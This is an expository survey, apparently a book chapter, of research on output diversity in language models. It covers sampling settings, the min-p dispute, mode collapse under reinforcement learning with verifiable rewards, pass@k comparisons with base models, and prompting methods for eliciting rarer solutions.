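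In some models, the token probabilities are a poor guide to how varied the output will be. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) told eight models to write long lists of numbers in given proportions. In one task, no number's target share was more than 20%. At temperature 1, four of the models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, generally put more than 90% of their probability on a single number at each step. But the favoured number kept changing, so the finished lists missed the target proportions by an average of only 2.4 percentage points per number. The other four models, including GPT-4o, spread their probability more widely at each step and missed by 3.1 points. A model that concentrates its probability at each step could write a well-mixed list and still give the same answer every time someone asks for just one number.

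### Why not look for the most probable text?

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, so researchers spent years trying more thorough searches, which often produced repetitive or otherwise defective text. Many blamed the models or concluded that the mode of a distribution over texts, meaning its most probable text, is a poor guide. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2024), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model can have a useless mode if its training data contains a little repetitive noise.

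For example, suppose one in every 10,000 training documents is the same line of junk, and the rest are all different and 200 tokens long. If each token in an ordinary document has a probability of about 30%, the whole document's probability is around $10^{-105}$. The junk line's probability is $10^{-4}$. This makes it by far the most probable text, although sampling would return it only once in 10,000 tries.

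Yoshida and colleagues got more fluent and relevant text when they searched only among texts of a given length. Some kinds of defective text remained, even in LLaMA-7B, the largest model they mention. Even a better search would do little for rare solutions, because it returns only one text.

### When the default is far ahead

Temperature works well when the alternatives are only slightly behind, as in the tree example. It fails when the gap is large. If the logits of the top two options differ by 14 points, or *nats*, sampling at temperature 1 picks the second about once in 1.2 million tries, and at temperature 2 about once in 1,100. For a 70–30 split, the temperature would have to be

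$$T = \frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 16.5.$$

Researchers have measured a gap of this size. At temperature 16.5, however, the model almost always picks a token other than the top two. Suppose there are 100,000 other tokens, each 30 nats below the top one. Each has about 16% of the top token's weight, so together they outweigh it by 16,000 to one. The top two options appear in the right ratio, but in fewer than one reply in 10,000.

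A top-k cutoff of 2 would solve this at one step if you knew that exactly two tokens were valid there. But the same settings normally apply to the whole text, so at a later step where the only correct token is 12 nats ahead, the sampler would pick the wrong one a third of the time.

### Valid tokens far down the list

*Sampling More, Getting Less* examines why these settings fail in real models. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 14 models and identified two separate problems. The first is in how models rank tokens. A token is valid if at least one valid text can follow it, and a model has good *order calibration* if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one.

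The researchers found many violations. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had begun a short story with the word "In". They forced it to continue with various tokens, then let it finish the story by greedy decoding:

| Rank of the forced token | How the story begins | Judge's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In 2045 | 10 |
| 201 | In Obsidian City | 10 |
| 208 | Ineeded | 7 |
| 507 | Inebriated | 10 |
| 10,002 | In Eco-Station 42 | 10 |
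| 23,606 | In gone | 7 |
| 42,273 | In cartoons | 10 |

A cutoff that keeps "Inebriated" must also keep "Ineeded". Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured this trade-off using *precision*, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and *recall*, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. They tested ten combinations of an open-ended request and a partly written answer, and let the cutoff change freely from one token to the next. Even the best possible cutoffs lost a good deal of precision or recall, and the trade-off worsened over three successive tokens.

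Larger models did only slightly better. Across nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, recall at 80% precision stayed low and did not rise steadily with size.

The labels behind these results are approximate. A model judged the finished texts, and its labels matched human ones about 81% of the time. The researchers counted a token as valid only if the text scored at least 9 for grammar, meaning and overall quality, which is a strict standard for a story. Greedy decoding might also turn a promising opening into a poor story, but replacing it with ten random continuations barely changed the results.

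In a further experiment, the researchers used the labels to remove all invalid tokens from the first two steps of an answer, then let the model continue normally. They compared the results with those of ordinary samplers, each at its most varied setting that kept at least 80% of outputs valid:

| Method | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|
| Valid tokens only, for two steps | 0.40 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
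| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| No cutoff | 0.25 |

So the models could produce more varied answers than they did with ordinary sampling. However, the margins of 0.11 to 0.15 on these scores overlap. The method also seems to have chosen evenly among the valid tokens, so some of its advantage may come from flattening the distribution rather than from removing invalid tokens.

### Too much probability at the top

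The second problem is how models divide probability among the valid tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat all valid answers as equally desirable, so a model has good *shape calibration* if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that can follow it. If a model is asked to name a random US state, each of the 50 names should have a 2% probability, so the token "New", which begins four of them, should have 8%.

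Real distributions are much steeper. The researchers found that probability typically falls by a roughly constant factor from each of the top tokens to the next, then more slowly through a long tail. Raising the temperature makes the top tokens' probabilities more even, but it also increases the combined probability of the tail, where most tokens are invalid.

Suppose a model writes a text in ten steps, and at each step the two valid tokens rank above all the others. Each token is ten times as probable as the next one in the ranking. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, valid texts.

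| Temperature | Split between the two valid tokens | Chance that the whole text is valid | Effective number of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91–9 | 90% | 21 |
| 2 | 76–24 | 35% | 248 |
| 3 | 68–32 | 9% | 516 |

(The effective number uses the entropy formula, as the researchers do.)

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that probabilities fall by a constant factor, that valid tokens rank first, that all valid texts have the same length, and that the number of valid choices at each position doesn't depend on the earlier tokens. If a text has $m$ positions with at least two valid choices and must be valid with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, then its diversity, the effective number divided by the number of valid texts, is at most

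$$e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)}.$$

The constant $c(\epsilon)$ is positive and approaches $\ln 2$ as the validity requirement becomes stricter. In that limit, each additional choice halves the maximum diversity. Real distributions don't follow the assumed curve exactly, so the theorem explains how the trade-off can arise but doesn't predict its size for a particular model.

To measure the trade-off between validity and diversity exactly, the researchers used tasks whose valid answers could all be listed. They asked models from four families to name a random state or to write a short series of random digits, in some cases with a condition on the sum. They calculated the probability of every valid answer instead of estimating it from samples. The trade-off was worse for longer series, as the theorem predicts. When the researchers raised the temperature on the state task, invalid answers gained a substantial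 share of the probability before the valid ones became equally likely.

They also tried a cutoff that kept only the top-ranked tokens, as many as were valid at each step. On the state task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reached perfect validity and diversity. The valid tokens were all at the top of the ranking, so the temperature could rise without letting in anything invalid. Ordinary top-k, top-p and min-p fell short because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. On the digit task with a condition on the sum, keeping the correct number of tokens was not enough, because some invalid tokens ranked above valid ones.

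### How small losses compound

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that even if a cutoff removes only a few valid continuations at each step, the total loss can be very large over a long text. This is because precision and recall for the complete text are each the product of their averages at each step.

They call a step *hard* if any cutoff that keeps precision high there loses at least a fixed share of the valid continuations. For example, suppose that at every hard step, a precision of 95% or more loses at least 10% of the valid continuations, and that the complete text must be valid at least 90% of the time. At most two steps can then have precision below 95%, because three would bring validity below $0.95^3$, or about 86%. With 20 hard steps, at least 18 each lose at least a tenth of the remaining valid texts, so at most $0.9^{18}$, or 15%, stay reachable. With 100 hard steps, at most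 about one in 30,000 stays reachable.

In general, if there are $m$ hard steps and the text must be valid with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of valid texts that stay reachable is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\rho\left(m - \frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)\right)$$

whenever the inner bracket is positive. Here $\eta$ is the largest loss of precision that still counts as small, and $\rho$ is the minimum loss of recall that comes with it, both expressed as negative logarithms. In the example, $\eta$ is 0.051 and $\rho$ is 0.105.

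The theorem applies to every rule that keeps the top-ranked tokens, however it sets the cutoff. But it assumes that a text has many hard steps, and the experiments on open-ended requests covered only three consecutive steps. It also assumes that the sampler chooses evenly among the tokens it keeps. A real sampler gives an invalid token near the cutoff much less than an equal share of the probability, so keeping a few such tokens reduces validity less than it would under the theorem's assumption.

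The theorem is also about how many texts a cutoff removes, not how many solutions. A model can still produce a solution with a million wordings if even one of them stays reachable, so a cutoff could remove nearly all valid texts without removing any solutions. It could also remove many solutions, as in the example of the alternative with 20 openings, and the theorem can't be used to tell which happens.

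Methods that do more than cut off the ranking can avoid this limit. A program that checks whether a partial answer can still lead to a valid one could keep "willow" and remove "rose". A different prompt or further training could change the ranking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recommend giving the sampler some signal of validity, but they don't build one that would work without knowing the answers.

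### What high temperatures cost

Tests of mathematical reasoning show how quickly validity can fall. Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Temperature | No cutoff | Top-p (0.9) | Min-p (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 48% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

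Min-p clearly helps at temperatures of 1.5 and 2, but no setting above temperature 1 in this table comes close to the accuracy of greedy decoding. Even with min-p, a third of the answers at temperature 1.5 are wrong, and someone who wants several correct methods for a problem would have to discard them.

Some of min-p's other high scores are less impressive than they look. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Mistral 7B scored 24.6% with min-p at temperature 3 and 0.5% with top-p. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Min-p kept the answers readable, but the result doesn't show that the model could still answer the questions correctly.

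The paper's evidence on variety is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues compared 20 settings each of min-p and top-p on GSM8K, and min-p generally gave more varied correct answers at the same accuracy. However, they ran this comparison on only one small model, and they measured variety with embeddings, which can reflect differences in wording as well as in method.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues also had people rate stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity, and reported that min-p "consistently" beat top-p. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the data and concluded that it does not support this claim.

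The original paper left out a third of the ratings, those for sampling without a cutoff, and compared the rest in a single statistical test that combined all conditions. Some of those conditions used top-p at 0.1, which keeps so few tokens that participants rated the diversity of its three stories at about 2 out of 10 on average. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the settings meant to give high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests. In written comments, more participants preferred sampling without a cutoff than preferred min-p.

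The ratings also give little sign that temperature itself made the stories more varied. At the high-diversity settings, min-p's diversity rating was 7.74 at temperature 1, 7.96 at temperature 2 and 7.66 at temperature 3, with a standard error of about 0.2. However, all 54 participants whose answers counted read the same three stories for each setting, so the ratings partly depend on which stories the sampler produced.

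Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing ratings and running a second study. They explained that Hugging Face's Transformers library, used in the first study, had applied temperature after the cutoff, which made the samplers behave more alike. For the second study, they used longer stories, a less extreme top-p setting and software that applies temperature before the cutoff. They say the second study reinforced their findings, and they still conclude in the revised paper that min-p is better for both quality and diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree, noting that min-p did better than the other samplers only in conditions where its own ratings were lower than at gentler settings, so a user could get better and more varied stories by lowering the temperature.

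The two sides also disagree about how to compare samplers. Nguyen and colleagues compare them at the same temperature, because users often choose a temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each sampler at its best settings, after equal amounts of tuning. They ran 18 models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures. In a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the models and that top-p did better for the other three. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, a second run gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two Gemma models.

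The second kind of comparison is a fairer test for someone who can change every setting. But this sweep was used to find the highest accuracy, which usually comes at low temperatures, so it couldn't show whether min-p gives more variety for a given loss of accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the original data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures.

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p in *Artificial Hivemind*, but much of the repetition remained. They concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a later critique that results from one sampler, which may never have increased diversity, don't show what a different prompt could do.

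## Does drawing many samples help, and what does reinforcement learning change?

Changing the sampling settings alters a solution's odds on each draw. Drawing more answers leaves the odds alone but gives a rare solution more chances to appear. If a solution has probability $p$, it turns up at least once in $k$ independent draws with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a solution has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 39% in 50 draws and reaches 95% after 299. As a rule of thumb, a solution with probability $p$ per draw needs about $3/p$ draws for a 95% chance of appearing. The draws have to be independent, so each one needs a new conversation, because seeing an earlier answer can make a model more likely to repeat it.

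Collecting every solution takes longer still. A model that chose evenly among six solutions would need about 15 draws on average to produce all six. If it chose the default 70% of the time and each of the other five 6% of the time, it would need about 38 draws on average. If it chose the default 95% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it would need about 228.

### One correct answer or several different ones

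Pass@k counts a problem as solved once any sample is correct. A model can therefore improve on pass@k while its correct answers become more alike:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 20% | 88% |
| Solution B | 10% | 1% |
| Solution C | 10% | 1% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 10% |
| Pass@8 | 98% | almost 100% |
| Different correct solutions expected in 8 draws | 2.0 | 1.2 |

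Counting the different correct solutions works in this example, but the count can also mislead, because it rises when more of the samples are correct. Suppose a weak model gives each of two correct solutions 5% of the time, and training raises these rates to 80% and 10%. The expected number of different correct solutions in eight draws rises from 0.7 to 1.6, even though the model now gives one solution eight times as often as the other.

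For this reason, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, look only at the correct answers and measure the chance that two of them give different solutions. This chance, which is one minus the collision probability, is zero when all the correct answers give the same solution and one half when they are split evenly between two.

### How one correct solution wins

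RLVR can favour common solutions even though it gives every correct answer the same reward. The model learns from its own samples, and common solutions appear in them more often.

Suppose a model gives solution A 30% of the time, solution B 10% and a wrong answer 60%. In 100 draws it produces about 30 copies of A and 10 of B. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.4, so every correct answer scores 0.6 above average, whichever solution it contains. These differences add up to 18 for A and 6 for B, so training reinforces A three times as much as B.

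In the simple softmax model from the section on tuning, this raises A's logit by 0.18 and B's by 0.06 for an update of size one, and lowers the wrong answer's by 0.24. The new probabilities are 38% for A, 11% for B and 50% for the wrong answer. Both correct solutions have gained, but A was 3 times as common as B and is now 3.4 times as common. The next update starts from this larger lead. Following the same rule in very small steps gives:

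| Correct answers | Solution A | Solution B | Effective number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 1.6 |
| 70% | 58% | 12% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 1.2 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 1.1 |

B gains at first, while there are plenty of wrong answers to take probability from, and later loses ground to A. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the general rule. If solutions $i$ and $j$ have probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and score $a_i$ and $a_j$ above average, then

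$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

When the scores are equal, the right-hand side is positive whenever $i$ is the more common solution, so its lead can only grow.

The concentration comes from how training proceeds, since the reward itself doesn't favour it. As d'Aliberti and colleagues point out, a model that is always correct earns the full reward however it divides its answers among correct solutions.

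The calculation is much simpler than real training. It gives each solution its own logit, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every solution and every problem, so training on one problem can change the answers to another. It also follows the average update in tiny steps, and omits any KL penalty and the clipping that real training uses to limit large changes.

Real training also uses small groups of answers, so chance affects the result. A group of 16 draws contains no copy of B 19% of the time when B has a probability of 10%, and 85% of the time when B has fallen to 1%. B gets no credit from a group that doesn't contain it. Chance can also put B ahead early on, which may be why some runs in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment settled on the number that the base model favoured less.

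*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the solution's current probability, which reverses the pressure. In the example, A's logit would now rise at a rate of 0.4 and B's at 0.8, until the two solutions were equally common. In practice, the method estimates the probabilities from the group of answers just drawn, so it still can't help a solution missing from that group.

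*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a penalty for an uneven split among the correct answers. It explains that a general bonus for randomness is a poor substitute because it applies to all outputs, so it can also make wrong answers more common.

### ModeBench

To see whether real models behave this way, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of problems for which a program can check both whether an answer is correct and which solution it gives. It has five types of task:

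| Task | What the model has to do | What makes a solution different | Known solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colour linked points so that no two neighbours match | Any point has another colour | 4–12 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The calculation has another structure | 2–8 |
| Python | Write a function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | The function returns another list of factors | 16–1,512 |
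| MathIR | Choose steps that solve an equation | The steps lead through other intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet limits on stock and diet | The set of ingredients is different | 8–40 |

The figures are for the easiest of five levels. In one Countdown problem, for instance, the goal is to make 18 from 3, 6 and 9. A model can add all three numbers, or multiply 9 by 6 and divide by 3.

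The researchers trained models on 384 problems of each type and tested them on 128 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, they compared the variety of correct answers before and after training with each of three RLVR methods on five tasks. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest change was in the Python task. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with Dr.GRPO, one of the three methods, it did so for as few as 22.

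Smaller models also lost variety. In all five Dr.GRPO runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the Python task, the model ended up writing exactly the same text every time it was given the same problem. Drawing too few answers doesn't explain the losses, because when the researchers drew 64 new answers per problem on graph colouring and PantryPlan, Dr.GRPO had still reduced variety in all 30 training runs they compared.

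d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven commercial and open models released in 2026, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These models solved almost every problem, but their effective number of solutions ranged from only 1.17 to 1.47. On the third level of graph colouring, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, and two correct answers to the same problem matched 95% of the time. Even choice among the valid colourings would have produced a match about 19% of the time.

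Tuning on demonstrations or preferences, rather than RLVR, may have narrowed the range of solutions these seven models give. Their developers have not released versions from before each stage of training, so the effects of the stages are hard to separate. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Removing hints about how to solve the MathIR problems added almost one distinct solution, on average, to a set of eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol.

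### Five hundred draws

If the missing solutions were merely uncommon, a few hundred samples should include many of them. The researchers sampled 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 480 problems.

| Task | Average solutions found, levels 1, 2 and 3 | Known solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.8, 1.4 and 1.3 | about 222, 336 and 355 |
| MathIR | 1.9, 1.0 and 1.0 | at least 5 |
| PantryPlan | between 4.9 and 6.9 | about 16 or 17 |

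In the Python task, 512 draws produced less than 2% of the known solutions, and less than 0.5% on the two harder levels. More draws would hardly have helped, since the last 256 added at most 0.07 solutions per problem on those levels, or no more than about one new solution per 3,700 draws. In PantryPlan, new sets of ingredients appeared more often, about once in 400 draws.

The Python figure depends heavily on what counts as a solution. One problem asks for factors of 18, 82, 91 and 93. There are four suitable factors of 18 and two of each of the others, which makes 32 possible lists. Few programmers would think of these as 32 different ideas, since a function that always returns the smallest factor solves the whole problem. d'Aliberti and colleagues also tried a coarser definition that treats the two factors in a pair, such as 2 and 9, as the same choice, which leaves this problem with only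 two solutions. The results for MathIR and PantryPlan are more informative, because a user could care about a different way of working through an equation or a different shopping list.

A model may still be able to produce a solution that doesn't appear in 512 draws. Even a solution with a probability of about 0.6% per draw has a one-in-twenty chance of not appearing in that many. Most people draw far fewer answers, so they probably won't see such a solution.

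Using two models helps a little, because different models often settle on different solutions. One test compared eight answers from a single model with a mixture of four answers from each of two models. For all 21 pairs of the seven models, the mixture contained more distinct solutions than the average of the two models alone, by 0.12 to 0.27 per problem. However, only ten of the mixtures beat both of their models. For the other 11 pairs, using only the more varied model would have worked at least as well.

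### Testing the mechanism with replay

The winner-takes-all account implies that a rare solution disappears because the model has to draw it again before training can reinforce it. If so, training on solutions the model has already found should preserve them. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this with a method called *replay*. The first time a model finds a correct solution during training, the software stores one example of it. From then on, the model regularly trains on all the stored solutions to a problem, with each given equal weight regardless of how often the model drew it.

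They also tried a version that stores only the first solution found for each problem. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the averages over the five tasks were:

| Training | Pass@8 | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO alone | 44% | 0.4% |
| With one stored solution per problem | 71% | 22% |
| With all solutions found, up to 16 | 80% | 37% |

Extra sampling did not have this effect. Giving ordinary training 50% more draws, through longer training or larger groups, left pass@8 at about 43% and the chance of a difference below 2%. Training on stored solutions in proportion to how often the model drew them, instead of equally, reduced the number of extra solutions in eight answers by about 0.3 per problem.

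These results support the account, but the middle row of the table doesn't fully fit it. Practising a single solution should make that solution more dominant, yet it produced more than half of the gain in variety. Some of the benefit must have another source, which may be that replay keeps training going when it would otherwise stall. Dr.GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and 98.5% of the groups in the Python task were like this.

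A strong KL penalty can keep more variety than replay. On PantryPlan, where the model's answers were varied from the start, two correct answers had a 93% chance of differing with the penalty, compared with 56% with replay, and pass@8 was also slightly higher with the penalty. But on MathIR, the same penalty cut pass@8 to 21%, compared with 82% for replay. Replay can only keep solutions that the model finds at least once. d'Aliberti and colleagues add that counting solutions doesn't measure their worth.

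They did find one use for the extra solutions. After collecting a set of answers, they withdrew an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. On the graph problems, sets of four correct answers from the replay-trained model were 20 percentage points more likely to include one that still worked. On MathIR, there was almost no difference.

### When the model before training overtakes the trained one

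A model that always returns the same correct colouring has lost variety but still solves the problem. A more serious loss occurs when training makes the only correct answers to a hard problem too rare to find, and drawing many samples can reveal this.

Suppose a model solves an easy problem 20% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the easy problem to 90% and lowers it on the hard one to 0.01%. The average success rate on one draw rises from about 10% to 45%. With 256 draws, the original model almost certainly solves the easy problem and has a 92% chance of solving the hard one, for an average of 96%. The trained model has only a 2.5% chance of solving the hard problem, so it averages 51%. The two models' curves of pass@k against $k$ therefore cross.

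Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported such crossings on every benchmark they tried. In mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with RLVR-trained versions. The trained models were ahead at small $k$, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of draws. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 draws.

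With that many draws, a model can reach a correct number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in less than 5% of its attempts at each, and for 24 of them at least one answer contained valid reasoning. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions that the base model could already produce, but does not teach it new ones.

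Later work has questioned both the crossings and this conclusion. Yang (2026) points out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of $k$ come from the same answers, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang devised a test for the whole curve and applied it to nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one passed, and only narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of tests.

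Limits on answer length also distort the comparison. Models that have not been through RLVR tend to write longer answers, and graders count unfinished answers as wrong. Yang compared the trained model DeepScaleR-1.5B with its starting model on the same 1,000 problems. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the starting model hit the limit in 31% of its answers, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it did so in only 6%, and the crossing passed the test.

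On 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit, Yang found real but small crossings for two models with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepScaleR was 7.6 percentage points ahead of its starting model at one draw and 2.0 points behind at 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. (All four had started from models already tuned on demonstrations, so this is not a comparison with base models in the strict sense.)

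### Which problems a trained model loses

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a correct solution on each draw, a group of eight draws will contain none 92% of the time. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that such groups give training nothing to reinforce, while updates from easier problems keep changing the shared parameters. The model can lose a rare correct approach before training rewards it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that problems at the edge of a model's ability give it no successful answer to learn from.

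Zhou's experiments fit this explanation. Training Qwen2.5-7B raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, from 10% to 25%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. On problems that the base model rarely solved in a single draw but usually solved within 256, pass@256 fell by 39 points. The size of that drop is uncertain because the paper lists more lost problems in this group than in the whole test set. When Zhou kept the model close to its base on problems that the base model had failed to solve in eight draws, overall pass@256 rose to 73% and pass@1 to 29%.

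Yang's results suggest that RLVR makes hard problems easier on average, though its effect can differ greatly between problems. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME competition problems in 14 of 128 draws. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The net loss at 128 draws came from a small group of problems. DeepScaleR never solved 33 problems that its starting model had solved at least once, and it solved only 12 that its starting model never had.

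On these lost problems, a single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the trained models' replies, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that they could still solve. In half of the cases, this answer was already the starting model's most common wrong answer. So training can make a wrong answer the default, even though the reward never favours it.

### Evidence that RLVR also adds solutions

A model can gain new abilities even if its pass@256 falls, because the score also counts the problems it can no longer solve. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not solve in 256 draws before training. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems as training continued. The gains don't prove that the model learned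 something new. A problem with a 0.1% chance of success per draw goes unsolved in 256 draws 77% of the time, so the model could probably already solve some of these problems on rare occasions.

Much of the decline in pass@256 came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yuan and colleagues call this *overtraining*. A problem that the model solves once in eight draws is already almost certain to be solved in 256, so further training on it can barely raise pass@256 but still makes the answers more alike.

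When Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct answer among eight draws, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. This is compatible with Zhou's claim that a model learns nothing from groups of answers that are all wrong, because the two used different training rules. Zhou's method compares each answer with the group's average, so eight wrong answers produce no update. Yuan and colleagues penalised every wrong answer directly, which shifts probability from common mistakes to other answers, including rare correct ones.

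Other training methods also avoid the loss. Yang trained several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and compared them with the base model on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 draws for the hardest ones. Four versions trained with GRPO, a common RLVR method, fell behind the base model after roughly 200 draws. At 4,096 draws, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A version fine-tuned on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and had solved 24 more problems by the end, although its answers had also become less varied.

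*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to a model still in pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. But this result doesn't show what would happen with several hundred draws, since Yang's GRPO models also stayed ahead well beyond 32.

With ten draws, the RLVR-trained model did better than the original model in all of Yang's comparisons at the longer limit. The original model's advantage appears only after dozens or hundreds of draws, and it helps only if the user can identify the correct answer among them.

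## Does asking for several alternatives recover rarer solutions?

In 512 separate draws, GPT-5.6 Sol missed most of the known solutions to some of d'Aliberti and colleagues' problems. Every draw started from the same prompt, so a rare solution was equally unlikely each time. A user can change those odds by asking for several answers at once, or for another answer that differs from the last. This often produces many more solutions, but the model also favours some alternatives over others.

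### The requests

| Request | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Direct | Tell me a joke about coffee. |
| List | Tell me five jokes about coffee. |
| Several turns | Tell me another joke about coffee, different from these. |
| Ban | Tell me a joke about coffee that is not a pun. |
| Verbalized sampling | Tell me five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each. |

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the direct request produces the same joke five times, about a coffee that files a police report because it got mugged. With verbalized sampling, the model writes five different jokes and gives them probabilities of 0.18, 0.12, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07. These probabilities are only estimates, because the model generates them as text instead of reading them from its logits.

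Prompts for verbalized sampling are often more detailed than this. One in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes instructions to estimate each response's probability "relative to the full distribution" and to sample at random from that distribution. The paper also describes a method with two separate calls, in which the model writes a plan at a temperature of 1.2 and then turns it into a full response at the default temperature. The high temperature varies the idea without garbling the final text.

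Banning techniques suits programming, where a user can rule out recursion, for example. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) describes a version called *denial prompting*, in which Lu and colleagues banned more techniques each time the model solved the problem. They used only very simple contest problems, and some of their bans concerned syntax more than the algorithm.

### Why a second answer differs from a second draw

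In two separate conversations, the probability of getting answer $y_1$ and then $y_2$ is $p(y_1 \mid x)\,p(y_2 \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt. In a list, or in a later turn of one conversation, it is

$$p(y_1 \mid x)\,p(y_2 \mid x, y_1).$$

The second factor now depends on the first answer. Lists in the training text rarely repeat an item, so the model is very unlikely to repeat an answer it has already given.

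Suppose a model gives four solutions probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. Suppose also that in a list it never repeats a solution and keeps the remaining ones in proportion. The chance that each solution appears among three answers is then:

| Solution | Three separate draws | One list of three |
|---|---|---|
| A (90%) | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| B (6%) | 17% | 92% |
| C (3%) | 9% | 78% |
| D (1%) | 3% | 29% |

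Rare solutions are more likely to appear in the list because A can take only one of its three places. But the list doesn't show how common each solution is, since A and D each appear at most once.

In a real model, giving one answer not only makes that answer less likely to be repeated but also changes the probabilities of the others. For example, five jokes in one list might all be puns because the first one was.

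Banning an answer rules it out without giving the model another to imitate, but the model may just switch to a different favourite. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it chose 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they added "Do not pick 42", it never chose 42, but it chose 37 in 52% of calls. A ban reduced the top answer's share more when they repeated the test with letters. GPT-4o first chose G in 47% of calls, and after G was banned, its most common choice was K, at 16%.

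### Verbalized sampling and plain lists

Verbalized sampling builds on the typicality argument described earlier, that preference tuning pushes a model towards its most typical reply. Zhang and colleagues add that the most typical reply depends on the request. If a user asks for one joke, it is a very familiar joke, and if the user asks for five, it is a list of related jokes. They argue that when the user asks for five jokes with probabilities, the most typical reply is a set of jokes that approximates the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

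When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to name US states with a probability for each, the stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of the state names in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text (KL divergence 0.12). Direct requests mostly returned a few states such as California and Texas. The method aims to undo the sharpening from later tuning, not to make all solutions equally likely, so if it works as intended, a state that people seldom write about should still get a low probability.

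To compare the methods, Zhang and colleagues used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. They collected 30 responses per prompt, writing them five at a time for lists and verbalized sampling. The scores are embedding diversity, averaged over the models and expressed as a percentage:

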